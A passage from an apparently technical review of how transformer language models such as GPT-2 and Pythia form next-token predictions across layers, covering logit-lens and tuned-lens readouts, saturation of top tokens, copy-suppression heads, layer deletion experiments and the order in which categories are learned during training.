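This design matters because GPT-2 ties its embeddings, using the same matrix for input and output tokens. If attention merely copies "dog" to the last position, the readout will favour related animals regardless of which word should come next. If the readout reflects a real next-word category, it should instead follow the columns of the table. Researchers would first have to check that the model's final output follows those columns, since "The dog chased the" could also continue with "ball".

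Let A be the average logit of the animal tokens minus that of the food tokens. The signal at layer ℓ is then

T_ℓ = A_ℓ(animal expected) − A_ℓ(food expected)

averaged over both rows. Each token's fixed advantage from the final shift cancels in this difference, and the averages remove the direct effect of list length. T_0 must be exactly zero, because the layer 0 vector of the final "the" is the same in all the prompts. The researchers could then report category mass relative to its average in unrelated texts, with the most likely word removed, and compare it with random word lists of the same size and frequency.

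The category would settle before the word if T_ℓ became clearly positive while the words' shares within the category still matched their usual frequencies. Comparing the logit lens with the tuned lens would show how much the layer where the category becomes readable depends on the readout, and adding Pythia-160M, which has untied embeddings, would help show how much it depends on tying. To test whether the model also uses the category information, the researchers could swap the last position's state between an animal prompt and a food prompt at each layer and measure which category the final output favours.

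## How predictions settle in later layers

In the five-token example, the readout at layer 6 already scores animals above foods, but "cat" and "dog" are still tied. At some later layer, "cat" moves into first place and stays there. Geva and colleagues (2022) call it a saturation event when the model's final top token takes first place for good before the last layer. The layer where this happens is the prediction depth, and Belrose and colleagues linked it to how late in training a model learns an example.

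### When the top token stops changing

Geva and colleagues counted saturation events in 10,000 examples of Wikipedia text, using GPT-2 medium and their 16-layer model. Adding up their layer-by-layer percentages gives this distribution:

| Where the top token settles | GPT-2 medium (24 layers) | 16-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the layers | 6.5% | 28.8% |
| Second quarter | 6.0% | 6.6% |
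| Third quarter | 14.7% | 18.9% |
| Last quarter, before the last layer | 38.9% | 30.5% |
| Last layer | 34.2% | 15.2% |

In 58% of examples, GPT-2 medium's top token changes for the last time in one of the final three layers. The 16-layer model's predictions settle much earlier, and Geva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 medium spreads the computation over more layers. The 16-layer model had also trained on text from the same collection as the test, so some of its predictions may settle early just because the test text resembles its training data.

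As in the five-token example, a tiny update can change the top token, so earlier blocks may already contain information about the 34.2% of GPT-2 medium's predictions that settle only in the last block.

Geva and colleagues found that the ten strongest value vectors in a layer of GPT-2 medium gave an average score of 1.3 to tokens that had just become the top prediction, while ten random value vectors from the same layer gave them an average of only 0.01. In the 16-layer model, the strongest vectors' average score was close to zero, but their highest score was 1.2 for tokens becoming the top prediction and 0.5 for tokens being replaced. One or two strong vectors may be enough to change the top prediction in that model.

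Other value vectors may help keep a settled prediction in place. Geva and colleagues grouped similar value vectors and looked for groups that produce unusually large updates. One kind, found in the upper layers, mainly raises the scores of unlikely tokens such as rare words. These tokens rank so low that raising their scores doesn't change the order of the leading candidates. Together with a second kind that raises the scores of common words, these vectors make up 1.7% of the value vectors in GPT-2 medium. They are most active when the input has at most three tokens or when the next token is easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Switching them off would test whether they help keep the leading token in first place.

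Saturation also leaves a recognizable pattern in the feed-forward modules. Geva and colleagues built a rule that stops the 16-layer model when the active groups of value vectors resemble those from earlier saturation events. With this rule, the model's prediction matched the full model's 94.1% of the time and skipped an average of 3.2 layers. Classifiers trained on the residual stream did about equally well.

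### The order of the runners-up

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, extended saturation from the top-ranked token to the rest of the ranking. They define the k-th saturation layer as the layer after which the k-th ranked token no longer changes. In an example from GPT-2 XL, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45, and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

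They applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles and compared the saturation layers of the top five tokens. On average, the first token settled before the second, the second before the third, and so on. But the analysis included only positions where the top token had settled within the first 85% of the layers (by layer 40 of 48). The "toy" example would not meet this requirement. In GPT-2 medium, the same cut-off would keep only about 37% of the examples that Geva and colleagues counted, so the result describes predictions that settle relatively early.

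To measure how consistent the order is, Lioubashevski and colleagues used a strict version of Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of token pairs that settle in the order of their final ranks, and D is the number that don't, including pairs that settle at the same layer. The average in GPT-2 XL was 0.187, which means about 59% of pairs settled in order. The value was above zero at 67% of positions. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the saturation layers gave an average as high, so the tendency to settle in order is unlikely to be due to chance.

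Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through separate tasks, determining the top token first, then the second, and so on. However, GPT-2 XL with random weights showed the same order more weakly, with an average of 0.082. An untrained network has learned no such tasks, so the researchers attribute the order to the architecture.

The arithmetic of rankings may explain much of it. If V tokens have random, normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the average gap between rank k and rank k + 1 near the top is roughly

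σ / (k √(2 ln V))

With GPT-2's vocabulary, the expected gap is 0.21σ between the first and second tokens, 0.11σ between the second and third, and 0.05σ between the fourth and fifth. An update too small to change the top token can still reorder the tokens below it, so lower ranks tend to settle later even if every block treats all tokens alike. Training usually gives the top token a larger lead, which could make this settling order more consistent.

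A classifier provides some support for the idea that the model settles each top token as a separate task. Lioubashevski and colleagues trained it to predict, from a single residual vector, how many of the top tokens had already settled. It was right 91.4% of the time in GPT-2 XL, where guessing would give 20%, and 86.1% in the untrained model, where guessing would give 33.3%. Accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the residual vectors with random vectors of the same mean and variance, so the classifier relies on information in the real vectors. But that information could be how far the leading token is ahead, since a larger lead would usually mean that more tokens have settled.

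Lioubashevski and colleagues also copied states from one position to another. In one text, GPT-2 XL predicts "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction settles at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". They took the state after layer 25 at "wanted" and used it as the input to layer 26 at "the". In 200 such pairs, the prediction often settled immediately if the copied state came from the saturation layer or later, but almost never did if the state came from an earlier layer.

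Much of this difference follows from the design. Both positions end with the same prediction, and a state copied after saturation already ranks that token first, while a state from just before saturation ranks another token first. The experiment shows that later blocks usually keep the top token in place even at a different position, but not that the state contains a separate signal marking the first task as finished. A more direct test would add the direction that the classifier uses while leaving the top token unchanged.

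Tokens that settle early are somewhat more likely to be right. When GPT-2 XL's first choice was wrong, its second choice was correct 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, but only 17% of the time if it changed in the last layer. Easier texts may produce both earlier settling and better second choices, so early settling does not necessarily cause the higher accuracy.

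### Which predictions settle early

The type of word also affects how soon the model's choice becomes readable. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the layer at which the token the model finally predicts first reaches rank 1. They gave each model 100,000 prefixes for each word type. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

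A token can reach first place before the prediction settles, because another token can still overtake it. Gupta and colleagues therefore also recorded the last time each token crossed into a given rank, and found the same pattern.

Neither measure fully separates the effect of word type from that of frequency. Early tuned-lens readouts mostly rank common words first, so "the" can seem to settle immediately whenever it is the final prediction, even if the model has computed nothing specific to that text. Comparing rare determiners with common nouns would help show whether word type matters beyond frequency.

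#### Answers with several tokens

For factual questions, Gupta and colleagues separately tracked each token of the answer, such as "New York City" for "The Statue of Liberty is located in". They used only answers that Pythia-6.9B predicted correctly.

| Token in the answer | Average layer where it first ranks first |
|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | about 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | about 27 |
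| Second token of a three-token answer | about 20 |
| Third token of a three-token answer | about 12 |

Later tokens are often easy to predict from the ones before. If the answer to a prompt about a statue is "New York City", the model can predict "City" from "New York" with little information about the statue. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the prediction of the first token takes longer to settle because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. But the sets of prompts differ, with 409 for the first token of a three-token answer, 846 for the second and 924 for the third. Tracking all three tokens in the same answers would give a cleaner comparison.

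In wrong answers, later tokens still appeared after fewer layers than the first token, but the first token of a long answer no longer took more layers than a one-token answer. If anticipating the rest of an answer always required extra layers, long wrong answers should have needed them too. The evidence is therefore stronger for later tokens being easier to predict than for the first token needing extra layers to anticipate them. GPT-2 XL shows the same general pattern, though only 98 prompts tested the first token of a three-token answer in that model.

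#### Two checks on the lens

Gupta and colleagues first checked these results by stopping at an intermediate layer and taking the tuned lens's top token as the output. At layer 10 of Pythia-6.9B, this token matched the final prediction almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words. In factual answers, it matched at earlier layers for tokens later in the answer. This early-exit test shows how useful the lens's predictions would be in practice, but it can't show whether the lens misrepresents the model, because the original measurement used the same lens.

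Activation patching avoids this problem because researchers change the model's state and observe its real output. Gupta and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D, and sentiment questions with the answers "positive" and "negative". They copied the state at the answer position from a sentiment question into an exam question, one layer at a time. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters when they copied the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it in a later layer.

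The tuned lens predicted where this change would happen. For exam questions, the predicted layer was the first at which the four answer options filled the top four ranks. The prediction worked for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B but failed for Llama3-8B, where "neutral" and lower-case letters took some of those ranks.

Gupta and colleagues describe the layers before the change as collecting the valid options and the layers after it as reasoning between them. The patching result supports the claim that the set of possible answers becomes fixed at the answer position, but it doesn't show how the model chooses within that set. In GPT-2 XL, the readout was extremely biased towards certain options, so a small model may collect the options without using the question well to choose between them. The patching also covers only questions with fixed options, while the findings about determiners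 and factual answers still depend on the tuned lens.

### Four proposed stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) combine observations like these into a general account with four stages. In the first, detokenization, the model joins word pieces, as Busigin and Pinter found in the second block of Llama2-7B. In the second, feature engineering, it uses the context to build up information about each token. Probes become more accurate in these layers, but readouts get only slightly better at predicting the next token.

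The third stage, prediction ensembling, combines this information into candidate next tokens. The last stage, residual sharpening, removes information that would only add noise to the prediction. As evidence, Lad and colleagues count feed-forward neurons by their effect on the output and find that, in the final layers, more neurons suppress particular tokens than promote them.

#### Deleting and swapping layers

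Lad and colleagues based the account partly on experiments with GPT-2, Pythia and other models. They deleted one block at a time by setting its contribution to zero, then measured the KL divergence between the normal output and the altered one. They also swapped neighbouring blocks. For blocks a and b, the normal and swapped results are

normal: h + F_a(h) + F_b(h + F_a(h))

swapped: h + F_b(h) + F_a(h + F_b(h))

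If neither block responds to what the other adds, both orders give h + F_a(h) + F_b(h), so swapping the blocks changes nothing. Swapping therefore tests whether the order of neighbouring blocks matters, while deletion tests whether the model needs a block at all.

The first and last layers were sensitive to these changes, and the middle layers much less so. This fits the idea that middle blocks make many similar contributions that work in almost any order. The early layers have to prepare the input for the rest of the model, and the last layers have to turn the result into one token.

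The same results could arise without separate stages. Many later blocks can compensate for a deleted middle block, but none can compensate for the last one. Setting a block's output to zero also removes any constant vector it adds to every text, which could worsen predictions even if the block contributed nothing text-specific. Replacing the output with its average would separate these effects by removing only the text-specific part.

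#### Sharp boundaries or gradual change

Researchers don't agree on the number of stages. Gupta and colleagues describe two, guessing and refining. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that divides the network into three: mixing in context, compressing it, and refining the output. The divisions overlap, but their boundaries evidently depend on the measurement used.

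Averages can also hide sharp changes. If every prediction switches from wrong to right in a single layer, but that layer varies from 5 to 24 across predictions, the average accuracy will rise smoothly. Looking only at the top token can make a gradual change in the stream look sudden. If the logit of "cat" minus that of "dog" rises steadily by 0.1 per layer, from −0.45 to 0.45, the top token switches from "dog" to "cat" in a single layer.

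A better test would align many predictions by the layer at which each settles and track the difference in logits between the top two tokens. A jump in that difference at the settling layer would support distinct steps, while a steady rise across layers would support gradual change. Until such evidence exists for small models, the four stages are best treated as describing which kind of processing is most common at a given depth. GPT-2 small has only 12 blocks, and joining word pieces may take several of them, so its stages probably overlap considerably.

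### When late layers reverse a prediction

Later blocks can also weaken the leading candidate. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied two attention heads in the last two blocks of GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10 (blocks and heads are numbered from zero). When earlier blocks favour a word that already appears in the text, these heads attend to that word and lower its logit.

For example, after "The cat sat at the window and watched the", earlier blocks might favour "cat" because other heads have copied it from the beginning of the sentence. Copying is often useful, but here "birds" is a better continuation. With invented logits, the two suppressing heads could have these effects:

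| | "cat" | "birds" |
|---|---|---|
| After block 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Head in block 11 | −2 | 0 |
| Head in block 12 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Final logit | 2.8 | 4 |

The second head does little because "cat" no longer has the highest logit. If researchers remove the first head, "cat" reaches block 12 with a logit of 5, and the second head may subtract 2. The final logit is then 3 instead of 2.8, so removing the first head changes it by only 0.2, although that head directly contributed −2.

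McDougall and colleagues found that removing head L10H7 often causes head L11H10 to take over, which they call self-repair. Most of L10H7's effect on the model's loss is direct, but up to half of its indirect effect passes through L11H10. If researchers hide L10H7's output only from L11H10, both heads should suppress the same word, and its logit should fall too far.

GPT-2 medium also has heads that suppress copying, and McDougall and colleagues found weaker cases in Pythia. Tied embeddings may make the mechanism easier to learn in GPT-2. The head has to match a predicted word in output coordinates with an earlier word in input coordinates, and these coordinates are closely related in a tied model.

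#### A category that loses probability

Late layers can also lower the probability of a whole category. Curth and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia and several other families on short stories about relatives. In a two-step story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The possible answers are 14 family words, such as "daughter" and "uncle". Curth and colleagues added up the logit lens probabilities of these words to get the category mass of family relations.

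In every model, including GPT-2 small, the category mass became very high about two thirds of the way through the network. In almost every model, it then fell somewhat in the final layers. Entropy fell when family words became readable and rose again near the output. Curth and colleagues suggest that the last layers may spread out the prediction to make it better calibrated.

This is some of the closest available evidence on next-word categories in small models, but it lacks a control for copying. The stories contain many family words, so attention could raise the probability of the whole category by copying them to the last position. Ending the same stories with a sentence that needs another kind of word would show how much of that probability comes from the expected answer rather than from copying. The late rise in entropy could also come partly from the lens, since training calibrates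 only the final distribution.

In Phi-4-Reasoning, a much larger model with 14 billion parameters, late layers sometimes replaced correct answers. Its readout was correct for up to 50% of the ten-step stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the output. The final top token was often a blank made of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format did not suit the model.

### New computation or small adjustments

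If later layers mostly strengthen or weaken existing candidates, they may add little to a deeper model except precision. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the length of each module's output with the length of the residual stream. In the large language models they studied, this ratio stayed fairly steady in the first half of the network, then dropped sharply around the middle. Skipping later layers also affected predictions less than skipping earlier ones. The researchers found no evidence that the models used later layers to combine intermediate results in multi-step questions.

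The relative contribution of each module would decline somewhat with depth even without any change in what the layers do. Suppose every module adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction. After n modules, the stream has a length of about √n, so the next module's relative contribution is about 1/√n. This is 0.5 after 4 modules and 0.25 after 16. Training could offset the decline by giving later modules larger weights, but weight decay discourages this. But the formula predicts a smooth decline, so it can't explain a sharp drop around the middle.

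A small update in a late layer can still determine the prediction, for example by making "dog" more likely than "cat" after earlier layers have made animal words likely. Researchers mainly disagree about whether late layers also perform new steps that depend on earlier results, such as working out that a son's sister is a daughter.

#### An abrupt choice between options

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that models choose between multiple-choice options abruptly at one layer and change little afterwards. They used the logit lens on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all larger than the small models considered here. For each model and dataset, they identified the layer where the average rank of the eventual answer improved most. These are the results for 100 questions that require combining facts:

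| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy from that layer on | Accuracy at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 27% | 51% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 38% | 56% | 62% |

The two middle accuracy columns are averages over layers. Some layer will always have the largest improvement, so the size of the jump matters more than the existence of a decision layer. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy jumps from near chance to almost its final value. In Llama-3.1-8B, the final accuracy is 15 percentage points above the average from layer 18 onwards. Removing all the layers after the jump, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest for efficiency, would therefore probably reduce accuracy more in Llama than in Qwen.

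The decision layer stayed the same across three of the four datasets, but in Llama it moved from layer 18 to layer 23 on the hardest one, a set of graduate-level questions. It didn't depend on whether a question had three, four or five options. Fine-tuning left the decision layer unchanged in nearly every case, but moved Llama's back to layer 18 on the graduate-level questions.

Accuracy also depended on how the options were labelled, however. When Qwen3-4B had to answer with Roman numerals, accuracy averaged 57% from layer 25 onwards and reached 77% at the output. If the model had fully chosen its answer by layer 25, the label style should matter less. The jump may partly mark where the model converts its choice into a letter that the logit lens can decode. The choice itself could have formed earlier, in directions that the lens does not detect.

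In a small trial with free-form answers to maths problems, Qwen3-4B's top token also tended to settle around layer 25, but the other candidate tokens showed no clear pattern. Predictions for ordinary text are therefore unlikely to settle at a single layer, especially since top tokens in GPT-2 medium settle at many different depths.

#### Harder questions and additional layers

Curth and colleagues used family stories to test more directly whether models use more layers for problems with more steps. Each story requires combining between two and ten relations, and the answer is always a single token. In several models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, correct answers became readable several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length and remained poor. Because these models did poorly on the task,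 their results provide little information about whether solving it would require more layers.

Curth and colleagues also traced how information moved through the stories. They changed one relation, such as "brother" to "father", then restored the original state at one position and layer. If this brought back the original answer, the restored state still contained information the answer depended on. In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers. It also reached the final position at earlier layers in longer stories about siblings, but not in longer stories with more varied relations. GPT-2 large was an exception to the general pattern, and each setting used at most 30 stories.

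To study small models that could solve the task, Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on 1,000 stories. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA to train small additional matrices in only the attention modules. Both methods produced models that solved new stories of familiar lengths.

After full fine-tuning, the correct answer became readable in the logit lens at later layers when the story was longer, particularly in the larger models. The LoRA models didn't have this difference in the logit lens, but patching tests showed that both kinds of model spent more layers moving and combining information for longer stories. The fully fine-tuned models also lost their general language ability and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 steps, while the LoRA models kept both abilities.

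Small transformers can therefore use more of their layers for problems with more steps when training rewards it. Curth and colleagues suggest that general language modelling limits this, because the model must reserve some layers for tasks such as joining word pieces. If that is right, the small late adjustments in pretrained models result more from what next-token training rewards than from a limit on what later blocks can compute.

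## Effects of model size, architecture and training

Most of the evidence so far comes from one model at a time. Comparing models requires matching their layers, and layer numbers alone aren't enough to do that. For example, layer 6 is the last layer of Pythia-70M, the middle of GPT-2 small and an early layer of GPT-2 XL.

| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 12 | 48 |
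| Blocks left after layer 6 | 0 | 6 | 42 |
| Halfway point | layer 3 | layer 6 | layer 24 |
| Depth after two blocks | 33% | 17% | 4% |

Relative depth is often a better guide than layer number when comparing models of different depths. For example, DistilGPT-2's readouts resembled GPT-2 small's much more closely at the same fraction of total depth than at the same layer number. But some steps take a fixed number of blocks in any model. If an earlier position has to compute something first, the result can't reach the final position before layer 2, which is a third of the way through Pythia-70M but only 4% of the way through GPT-2 XL.

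### Prediction quality across the Pythia sizes

Layers can also be matched by how good their predictions are. Belrose and colleagues plotted perplexity against layer for the Pythia models and the closely related GPT-NeoX-20B. With the tuned lens, predictions generally improved from one layer to the next at every model size.

The same perplexity can mean different things in two models, because larger models end with better predictions. Let L_ℓ be the average of −ln q_ℓ for the actual next token. The share of the total improvement that a model has made by layer ℓ is then

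(L_0 − L_ℓ) / (L_0 − L_final)

Suppose a small model and a large model each start with a loss of 7 nats, and the loss ends at 3.5 for the small model and 2.5 for the large one. At the layer where each model's loss reaches 4 nats, the small model has made 86% of its total improvement and the large one only 67%.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether each block in Pythia-6.9B moves the residual stream in a direction that lowers the loss. They measured the cosine similarity between each block's update and the gradient of the loss. This similarity is negative when a small step along the update improves the prediction, and it was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but the similarity for random vectors of the same length rarely fell below −0.0006. Most of each update therefore does not directly improve the current prediction.

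Belrose and colleagues removed a model's 32 blocks one at a time and found that only removing the first block greatly increased the loss on real text. Lad and colleagues found that the last layers were sensitive too, but they measured how far the output distribution moved. Removing a late block can change many probabilities without making the prediction much worse on average.

### Width and depth in TinyStories models

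Eldan and Li varied the width and number of layers in models small enough to train in at most 30 hours on one graphics card. GPT-4 graded the models' completions of about 50 story beginnings, ten for each beginning. Eldan and Li concluded in 2023 that knowledge of facts depends more on width, while keeping track of the context depends more on the number of layers.

In one prompt, Alice and Jack meet a girl called Jane, who asks for their names. The one-layer model continued with Jack saying "I'm Jane", while a four-layer model answered "I'm Alice and this is Jack." The one-layer model failed every prompt of this kind but got some facts right, whereas a model of width 64 sometimes kept track of the context but got no facts right.

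These comparisons mix the shape of a model with its size. A block of width d has about 12d² weights, so a single block of width 1,024 has 32 times as many weights as eight blocks of width 64. The published scores include several pairs with equal numbers of block weights, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Width × layers | Weights in blocks | Loss | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
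|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 8 | 1.6M | 1.65 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 6.87 |
| 256 × 2 | 1.6M | 1.60 | 7.50 | 7.20 | 7.23 |
| 256 × 8 | 6.3M | 1.38 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 7.92 |
| 512 × 2 | 6.3M | 1.39 | 7.72 | 7.90 | 7.76 |
| 512 × 4 | 12.6M | 1.27 | 8.35 | 8.50 | 8.34 |
| 1,024 × 1 | 12.6M | 1.49 | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.09 |

In the first two pairs, eight narrow layers and two wide ones score within 0.4 points of each other. In two further pairs, at 0.4 and 25 million weights, the wider model scores higher on consistency in one and the deeper model in the other. Having only one layer clearly lowers scores, by a full point on consistency and more than two on following instructions. These results are therefore better evidence that one-layer models have a particular handicap than that width and depth trade off in general. The models aren't perfectly matched, because a wider model also has a larger embedding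 matrix.

Training data matter at least as much as model shape here. A 12-layer TinyStories model of width 64 scored 6.19 for grammar and 4.75 for consistency, while GPT-2 small, with about a hundred times as many parameters, scored 5.40 and 4.32 on the same stories.

Eldan and Li also report that their smallest models are easier to interpret than larger ones. Some attention heads attended to nearby tokens and others to tokens related in meaning, and feed-forward neurons typically responded to tokens with the same role in the sentence. Small size alone probably doesn't explain this, since neurons in Pythia-70M often respond to unrelated phrases. Eldan and Li trained their models on children's stories, which contain fewer unrelated phrases for a neuron to respond to.

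### A three-layer model with weights predicted from word statistics

In larger models, researchers have to use a layer's behaviour to infer what it has learned. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses the training text to derive what a layer has learned in a simplified model with attention but no feed-forward modules. The model's residual stream has one coordinate per vocabulary word, so the starting vector is 1 at the current word's coordinate and 0 elsewhere.

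The derivation covers the start of training from very small weights. After s steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the main terms are approximately

output matrix ≈ sη B

value matrix ≈ (s²η²/2) Φᵀ Bᵀ

attention matrix ≈ (s⁴η⁴/8) Q

Here B contains bigram statistics. With V words in the vocabulary, its entry for word i followed by word j is

B_ij = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/V

The matrix Φ holds context statistics, or how often one word appears anywhere before another. In TinyStories, it links "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "water". A third statistic, BᵀB, measures interchangeability, which is high when two words tend to follow the same words, as "happy" and "sad" do. Q combines these statistics into a measure of how much one word helps predict what follows another, so attention favours informative words.

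The powers of sη determine the order of learning. If sη is 0.1, the three multipliers are 0.1, 0.005 and about 0.00001. The model first learns which words follow each other (bigram statistics), then associations with the wider context, and last which earlier words to attend to. The formulas are the same for every layer, so the bigram statistics learned first are not specific to the first layer.

To test the formulas, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories, limited to the 3,000 most common words. With a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs. With a rate of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100.

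The model had learned little by then. Its loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for equal probabilities over 3,000 words, to 5.35, a perplexity of about 210. Eldan and Li's one-layer models reached losses of about 1.5, although with a different vocabulary. The formulas therefore describe a model early in training better than a fully trained one.

Im and colleagues looked for the same statistics in Pythia-1.4B, which does have feed-forward modules. They ran each vocabulary token through the model on its own and compared the similarities between the resulting states with those the theory predicts. Early in training, the similarities closely matched the predictions at every layer, and the attention weights did so at every layer except the first. Later in training, the match weakened, starting with the earlier layers.

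Leaving out a layer's feed-forward output noticeably changed the similarities only at the first layer. This fits the idea that Pythia's first feed-forward module acts as a second embedding. But the test used single tokens without context, so it covers only what the model stores about the current word.

### Semantic roles in models of 0.4 to 57 million parameters

Semantic roles describe who did what to whom, such as whether a dog is chasing or being chased, which the meaning of "dog" alone doesn't determine. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) studied these roles in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. They trained four models with two to eight layers on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each model received a question such as "Who took a walk?" with a sentence that contained the answer, and a linear readout had to mark where the answer started and ended.

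The scores are F1 percentages, which measure the overlap between the marked words and the right answer. The baseline was the same architecture with random, untrained blocks.

| Weights in blocks | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained blocks, frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
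| Stricter test, random blocks | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Stricter test, pretrained blocks | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |

Pretrained blocks outperformed random ones by 12 to 19 points in the main test, where the token embeddings were adjustable and training could adapt the input to the task. In the stricter test, only the linear readout and the embedding of one separator token could change. The advantage fell to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger models and was not significant in the two smaller ones.

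The pretrained blocks therefore contain something useful for finding roles, but most of the advantage in the main test depends on adapting the embeddings to them. The stricter test may miss some role information in the smallest models, because a single separator token must convey the task format through only two to four blocks.

#### The best layer for finding roles

The layer with the best probe score differs greatly between model families, even when depth and width match.

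| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 17 | 71% |

The best layer moves towards the output as model size increases in Pythia but away from it in GPT-2, although Griffiths and Musolesi describe a consistent depth gradient. In their own four models, the best layer number also rises with size. If they count blocks from zero for this result, as they do in their neuron tables, the best state is always the last block's output or its normalized version. In that case, the number rises only because the larger models have more layers.

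A "middle layers" result for one model family may therefore not hold for another, just as two models with a billion parameters had opposite profiles for idioms. Tied embeddings are one possible reason, since GPT-2 has them and Pythia doesn't. But Griffiths and Musolesi's own models, which peak at the end, also have tied embeddings and are otherwise similar to GPT-2, so we can't tell from them whether tying or another part of the design is responsible.

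In both GPT-2 and Pythia, switching off neurons that respond to the agent, the one who acts, had less effect in larger models. The researchers identified up to 20 neurons per layer that respond selectively to roles, and switched off those for the agent. This lowered the score for agents by 9.4 points in GPT-2 small but by only 0.8 in GPT-2 medium. In Pythia, it lowered the score by 8.3 points at 70M parameters and 1.5 at 160M, and had no clear effect at 410M. Switching off random neurons changed the score by at most 0.4 points.

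Layers in Pythia-410M are only twice as wide as those in Pythia-70M, so twenty neurons make up half as large a share of each layer. Larger models seem to spread this information over more neurons, so a neuron that matters in a small model may have no equally important counterpart in a larger one.

### Categories over the course of training

Categories can appear at different points in training as well as at different layers. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) studied 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small across 400,000 training steps to find out whether the model first learns what a class of verbs has in common or what is particular to each verb.

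The experiment used sentence beginnings such as "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the" and "Toby accordingly goes to the". The next word is usually a recipient after a verb of giving and a place after a verb of motion, so the experiment measures a next-word category that depends on the verb. The data had 35 verbs of giving and 36 of motion, with about 1,900 sentences for each class.

For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's next-token distributions over all of its sentences. They compared two verbs' averages, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

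D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

It is zero when the distributions are identical and at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions. Here is an invented example with only two possible next words:

| Verb | "public" | "airport" | Divergence from "give" |
|---|---|---|---|
| give | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| sell | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
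| go | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.020 |

"Give" is closer to "sell" than to "go", which is class-level behaviour. The difference between "give" and "sell" is word-specific.

The researchers measured word-specific learning by averaging each verb's divergence from the other verbs in its class, and class-level learning by counting the verbs that were significantly closer to their own class than to the other one. When they compared verbs of giving with verbs of motion, class differences appeared 50 steps before word-specific ones. When they compared verbs like "speak (with)" with verbs like "spray (with)", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time.

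In a baseline that counted which words follow each verb, the verbs of giving diverged from one another first, and the classes separated only after more data. GPT-2 small showed a different order, so its order is not an automatic result of the text.

The 50-step lead is less certain than the general finding. A significance test over dozens of verb pairs can detect a tiny but consistent class difference, while word-specific learning counts only once an average has visibly risen. The class measure might therefore show a change first even if both kinds of learning began together.

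Jian and Manning found a stable order for other constructions too. In all three training runs, the model distinguished verbs that need an object before step 100, the verb classes after step 100, and relative clauses after step 1,000. The study did not control for how common each construction is, so frequency may explain part of this order.

#### Why this order may not hold across layers

At every checkpoint, these measurements come from the final output, after all 12 blocks, so they don't show which block produced the class difference.

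The order in which a model learns to predict a category and a specific word could easily differ from the order in which its layers add them. Suppose that at training step 300, only the last block raises the scores of recipients after "gave". By step 100,000, an attention head in block 4 copies a specific name from earlier in the text, while the last block still raises recipients as a group. The specific name is then added in an earlier layer than the category, even though the model learned the category first.

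Categories can also come first in training because examples of 35 verbs all push the model towards predicting recipients, while only sentences with "sell" teach it what is particular to "sell". The shared preference can therefore grow faster. This doesn't apply to depth, because a trained model no longer learns from examples as its blocks process a sentence.

Researchers could compare the two orders directly by fitting a tuned lens to several checkpoints and calculating the same divergences at every layer. Each checkpoint needs its own lens because the coordinates of the residual stream may change during training.

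### Examples that settle late in both senses

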